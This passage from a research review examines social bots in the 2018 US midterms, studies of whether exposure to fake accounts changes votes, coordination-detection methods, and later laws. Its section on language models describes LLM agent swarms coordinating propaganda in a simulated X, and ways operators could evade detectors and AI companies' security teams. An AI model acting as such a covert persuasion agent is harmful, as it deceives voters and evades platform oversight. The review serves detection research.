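Ferrara, a co-author of that paper, reasons that accounts in a high k-core are more embedded and "thus influential". But simulations in *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition* showed that in some real networks, accounts near the core are not very influential spreaders. The 2024 review *A new sociology of humans and machines* describes Twitter bots as acting from the edge of the network, rather than its core, and targeting central humans.

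A more direct test is to count only the retweets an account receives. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, did this for the Yellow Vest protests in France in late 2018, with about 880,000 Twitter users, and the Catalan independence referendum of 2017, with about 630,000. They used their own detector to sort accounts into humans, unverified bots and "media", their term for accounts that behaved like bots but had Twitter's verified badge. The media accounts belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures.

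The unverified bots retweeted more than one would expect by chance, but after taking into account followers, accounts followed and retweets made, González-Bailón and De Domenico found bots only slightly more central than humans. Media accounts were far more central than either, but there were so few of them that they received only a small fraction of all retweets. The bots reached more people in total, and the researchers say some users may have seen enough bot content to offset what they saw from the media.

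These were different events, and the detector labelled about 40 percent of accounts as bots, so the results may not apply to the midterms. Luceri and colleagues could have made a similar comparison, since their data included 22,700 verified accounts.

An account that retweets heavily can matter even when few people retweet it, because its followers still see the posts. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 5.2 percent of the registered voters in their panel followed a supersharer. On average, supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to these followers. The midterm study does not report how many followers the bots had or how often people saw their tweets.

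### Whether exposure changed minds

A person can see or share a post without changing their mind. Luceri and colleagues had no data on opinions or votes, so their study cannot show whether the bots persuaded anyone.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users several times during the 2016 election and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation whose accounts posed as Americans. These accounts were not necessarily bots, but the question of whether fake accounts influence voters applies to both.

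Most people saw few of the Russian posts. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, mostly because accounts they followed had retweeted the posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who already tended to favour Trump, were by far the most exposed.

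Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views and voting preferences before and after the campaign. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in political positions, perceived polarisation or votes. In 17 of 18 tests on issue positions and polarisation, they could rule out all but small relationships. They estimated a shift in voting of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a plausible range from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. That range includes effects that could matter in a very close state. The study was observational, so it can't establish what caused people's views to change or stay the same.

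More recent data from Facebook are similar in several ways. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 networks of deceptive accounts that Meta, Facebook's owner, had identified. The networks reached at least 37 million US Facebook users, about 15 percent of the platform's active US adults. The most widely seen network, run by the US marketing firm Rally Forge, reached 1.3 million people directly and 13 million through reshares by users outside the network. But among study participants who saw any posts from a deceptive network in the weeks before the election, those posts made up on average only 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed.

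For the two networks with enough survey data, people who saw their posts were worse at telling true from false information. This link largely disappeared once the researchers compared them with people of similar politics, media habits and other characteristics. Appel and colleagues warn that unmeasured differences could still distort the results, which therefore do not show whether the networks had an effect.

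Experiments can avoid this problem by changing what people see. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes one in which Guess and colleagues (2023) showed people fewer reshared posts in their feeds and found no effect on polarised opinions. That suggests resharing does not easily change opinions, though the experiment covered reshares in general, not specifically those from bots.

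Bots have changed people's views and behavior in other experiments. Bail and colleagues (2018) exposed conservatives to a bot that reshared liberal posts, and the conservatives' positions became more extreme. Munger (2017) had bots reply to people who had posted racist tweets. Those people then posted less racist content when the replies came from bots with certain profiles.

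## What the study offers for detecting bots and for policy

Luceri and colleagues conclude with two "actionable insights", a phrase from their subtitle. The first is that hyperactive bots were tweeting long before the election and fuelled conspiracy theories. The second is that more bots that wrote original content joined as the vote approached. These findings suggest monitoring early, concentrating on hyperactive accounts and looking for a rise in original tweets near election day. The researchers also call for intervention against the spread of misinformation, because a third of humans' retweets shared content from bots.

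"Down the Bot Hole" does not build a detector from its observations or propose a rule for flagging accounts. It also does not say who should intervene, or whether Twitter should suspend the accounts, label them or show their posts to fewer people.

### Testing the signals as rules

The figures below, calculated from the paper's tables, provide a rough test of such rules. They assume that all the bot labels are correct.

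| Accounts flagged | Number | Share labelled bots | Share of all bots caught | Share of bot tweets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 943,126 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| First seen by mid-February | 320,000 | 19% | 33% | 81% |
| Hyperactive | 83,701 | 38% | 17% | 88% |
| Hyperactive and first seen by mid-February | 51,000 | 37% | 10% | 72% |
| First seen in the election period | 109,600 | 22% | 13% | 0.4% |

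Flagging every hyperactive account would have caught the accounts that posted 88 percent of bot tweets. But it would have missed 83 percent of the bots, and 62 percent of the flagged accounts were labeled human. Flagging only the hyperactive accounts that arrived early would shorten the list without making it more accurate, since 19,000 of those 51,000 accounts were bots, almost the same share as among all hyperactive accounts.

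Even these results are probably too favourable, because the bot labels partly reflect tweeting rate. The researchers also calculated hyperactivity from a full year of tweets, whereas in February Twitter would have had only a few weeks of midterm tweets. Some accounts that looked hyperactive then would have slowed down later.

Original content is a less useful criterion for detecting bots. Over the year it made up 18 percent of humans' posts and 14 percent of bots' posts, so flagging accounts that write a lot of their own tweets would probably catch mostly people. The rise in original content that Luceri and colleagues describe is a difference between groups of bots, so an analyst can see it only after deciding which accounts are bots.

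A platform's response to a flagged account should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. Suspending all hyperactive accounts would have removed 37 million bot tweets, but also 34 million human tweets, or 60 percent of all human tweets. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Detecting influence campaigns on X with AI and network science*, about Luceri's later research, cites the risk of suspending legitimate users as a reason to want very precise detectors.

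Limiting how much an account can post, or how widely the platform spreads its posts, does less harm than suspending it if the account was wrongly labeled a bot. The early hyperactive bots averaged about 1,600 midterm tweets each. A limit of two a day, or about 730 a year, would have cut their total by more than half. Early hyperactive humans averaged about 890, so the limit would have affected many of them too, though probably less. Bot operators could get around the limit by spreading the same posts over more accounts.

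### The accounts that returned in 2020

Luceri and colleagues were especially worried that so many of the accounts, 62 percent of them, turned up again in the discussion of the 2020 presidential election. Breaking that figure down by group gives the following shares:

| Accounts in the 2018 data | Bots that returned | Humans that returned |
|---|---|---|
| Early and hyperactive | 84% | 81% |
| Early and ordinary | 70% | 79% |
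| All others | 39% | 57% |

The early hyperactive bots, the researchers' most alarming example, returned barely more often than equally active humans. In the other two groups, bots returned less often than humans.

The low return rate among later bots could mean that someone set up the accounts for one election and then abandoned them, or that Twitter suspended them. Some may also have been human newcomers whom Botometer mistook for bots and who lost interest in politics after voting. Across all accounts, suspension and deletion explain only a small part of the losses. About 93 percent of the accounts still existed in October 2020, so at least four in five of those missing from the 2020 data were still on Twitter.

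An account that returned in 2020 had survived, and a person or program had used it to discuss another election, but its return does not show that it was automated or that Twitter had overlooked a violation of its rules. Looking for the same accounts in 2020 would have been an easy and useful check if investigators had confirmed a network of fake accounts in 2018, but the 2018 study had no confirmed list.

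### Looking for coordinated groups

Luceri later moved to the University of Southern California and began to look for groups of accounts that act together. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), other researchers also began looking for such groups because sophisticated campaigns mix automated accounts with ones that people run. This approach also helps detect operators who spread their posts over many accounts, since similarities between the accounts can reveal the group even when each account looks normal.

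Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, compare accounts on five behaviours: retweeting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags in the same order, retweeting the same people very quickly, and posting similar text. For links, the method starts with a list of which account shared which link. It then gives rare links more weight, since thousands of unconnected people may share a popular news story. A common formula for this is:

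weight = times the account shared the link × log(all accounts ÷ accounts that shared the link)

Each account now has a list of weights, one for each link. To compare accounts A and B, the method multiplies their weights for each link, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The result is 1 if the two accounts shared the same links in the same proportions and 0 if they shared no links in common. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts. A and B both share a popular article, which 500 accounts shared, and two obscure links that nobody else shared. C shares the popular article and one link that five accounts shared. Without the weights, A and C have a similarity of 0.41 because they both shared the popular article. With the weights (using natural logarithms), their similarity drops to 0.01, while A and B still score 1.

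The method then builds a network in which stronger links mean greater similarity, and calculates each account's eigenvector centrality. An account scores high if it has strong links to other accounts that also score high. An organised campaign should produce many accounts that all resemble one another, whereas two friends with the same taste in news may closely resemble only each other. The method then removes accounts with low centrality and treats the rest as possibly coordinated. The researchers also combined the five networks into one, linking two accounts if they were linked in any of the five.

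They tested this on 49 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had tied to campaigns in six countries or regions and from ordinary users who had discussed the same topics. The combined network ranked a random campaign account above a random ordinary account 84 percent of the time. Older methods, which looked only at the strongest similarities between pairs, did so between 47 and 61 percent of the time with their usual settings.

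That is a much better test than the 2018 study had, because the labels came from Twitter's own investigations. But the comparison may have been too easy. The researchers had the full history of each campaign account but at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user. In the Chinese data, campaign accounts averaged about 2,700 tweets and ordinary users 46. Accounts with more tweets have more chances to overlap with others. The researchers also tried using synchronised posting times, but dropped them because they did little to identify the campaign accounts. This is another reason to doubt that the matching weekly activity of bots and humans in 2018 is good evidence of who was behind the accounts.

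### What coordination detection found in 2024

*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri, Minici and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter version to posts about the US presidential election from May and June 2024. It flagged 764 accounts on X, 233 channels on Telegram and 25 accounts on Facebook, in each case less than 2 percent of the total. The 2018 study labelled almost 20 percent of its accounts as bots, but the two figures measure different things and both depend on the cutoff. For the text comparison in the 2024 study, the researchers kept only the most central 0.5 percent of accounts.

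On Telegram, about 1 percent of the channels posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media. On Facebook, the 16 accounts flagged for posting similar texts all belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network. They were coordinated, as a media company's accounts would be, but the researchers found almost nothing misleading in their posts. Someone still has to review flagged accounts to determine whether they are part of a deceptive campaign.

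In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) examined 793,000 videos from August and September 2024 and found 68 accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags. All the usernames began with the same presidential candidate's name, the accounts posted within five minutes of one another, and every video carried the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices. Together, these kinds of evidence make a far stronger case for coordination than a single score would.

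Posting times were useful on TikTok, though they had been of little use on Twitter. Similar transcripts and replies to the same people were not useful on TikTok. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts. Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* that more than 75 percent of a network they had identified remained active on X.

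Comparison groups matter as much for this method as for the earlier bot studies. Previous research had suggested that different governments coordinated their campaigns on Twitter. In *Beyond interaction patterns* (2025), Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, including Luceri, added a control group of ordinary users and found no evidence of such coordination.

Newer research partly supports the advice to watch early, but for a different signal. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 99 Reddit accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and about 12,000 ordinary users. They trained classifiers on the order in which users took actions such as starting a thread or replying. Using an account's first three actions, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 91 percent (the score reflects both missed accounts and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). A classifier based on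 the text of the posts reached 74 percent. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads in a row, while ordinary newcomers tended to reply to existing ones.

The sample is small and comes from one campaign, with accounts dating from 2015 to 2018. Detectors of this kind often fail against new opponents. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found that detectors with F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 on one state's campaigns scored 0.52 to 0.55 on another's.

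### Language models and the cost of original posts

Large language models have made original tweets and replies nearly as easy to automate as retweets, so the 2018 study's assumption that they are harder to automate no longer holds. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Rand and colleagues, 2025) says that such tools can cheaply produce falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people. King's College London's *AI propaganda factories* describes systems that keep up a consistent persona and hold conversations without human help, and that both governments and private groups could run. A group that runs a model on its own computers also avoids AI companies' security teams, which might otherwise notice the campaign and shut it down.

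A high share of retweets is therefore a weaker sign that an account is automated than it was in 2018, and a rise in original posts no longer suggests that an operator has invested in better bots. The study's most reassuring result, that people seldom replied to bots, may not hold for bots that can carry on a conversation.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), which Luceri co-wrote, simulates what such bots might do together. It used an imitation of X with 50 users, all run by the same language model. Ten were assigned to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In the first setting, the ten were given only their goal. In the second, they were also told who their teammates were, and in the third, they periodically reviewed their results and adopted a joint strategy.

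| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces almost as much coordination as planning together. But the campaigners already re-shared one another's posts heavily in the first setting, which left little room for improvement. The appendix also describes the prompt in the second setting as containing "explicit instructions for coordination", although according to the main text the agents received no coordination guidelines. The experiment therefore does not clearly separate the effect of knowing the teammates from the effect of being told to work with them.

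The researchers ran each setting only three times, and the "ordinary users" who adopted the hashtag were language models too, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react. Ballon (2026) reports in the University of Southern California news article *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

The simulated campaigners, as a group, were easy to distinguish from ordinary users. Their posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.6 for ordinary users, and their re-shares overlapped about three times as much. The researchers therefore advise platforms to look more at how accounts behave together and less at individual posts. But the simulation had no detector for the agents to evade, and real operators could instruct their bots to vary their wording and avoid re-sharing one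 another. Luceri also told Ballon that platforms may hesitate to remove bots aggressively because doing so could reduce their number of active users.

### Whether researchers could repeat the study

Repeating the study would require tweets and bot scores, and both are harder to get now. Researchers canceled or suspended many projects because X ended free access to its data, according to Yang and colleagues. Botometer also relied on that access to fetch an account's data before rating it. Its makers turned it into an archive of scores from before June 2023, so it doesn't cover accounts opened since then.

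The IDs of the 2018 tweets are still public, but researchers would have to pay X to retrieve the tweets or get them another way. They would probably recover fewer than the 74 percent that Luceri and colleagues obtained in 2019, because users have had years to delete tweets and accounts. The original team could still do much with the data it already has, such as repeating the analysis at several bot thresholds.

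Researchers can still study newer elections by other means. Cinus and colleagues collected 6 million posts through X's web interface in 2024. For Facebook, they used CrowdTangle, a research tool that Meta has since shut down. Such collections depend on what a platform shows or tolerates, so it is hard to know what they leave out or to compare one election with the next.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, but in early 2024 Yang and colleagues were unsure whether this would work in practice. Detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The Act's access rules cover research on risks within the EU, so a study of American midterms might not qualify.

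### Disclosure laws

California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019, after the midterms. It prohibits deceiving people in the state about a bot's artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot complies with the law. The law applies to the person using the bot and does not require platforms to look for violations.

The law would have covered few of the study's concerns. It applies to accounts whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, automated, whereas Botometer's makers also count partly automated accounts as bots. The law does not restrict people who post constantly by hand, or stop a clearly labelled bot from retweeting all day. A Botometer score above 0.3 would also be very weak evidence in court.

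The EU's AI Act has broader transparency rules, which cover AI systems that interact with people and some AI-generated content. According to the TechLetters newsletter *AI propaganda factories*, these rules should work for companies that openly sell conversational bots but not for covert operators, who would leave off the label. A disclosure rule can give authorities grounds to act against a hidden bot, but they need other ways to find it first.
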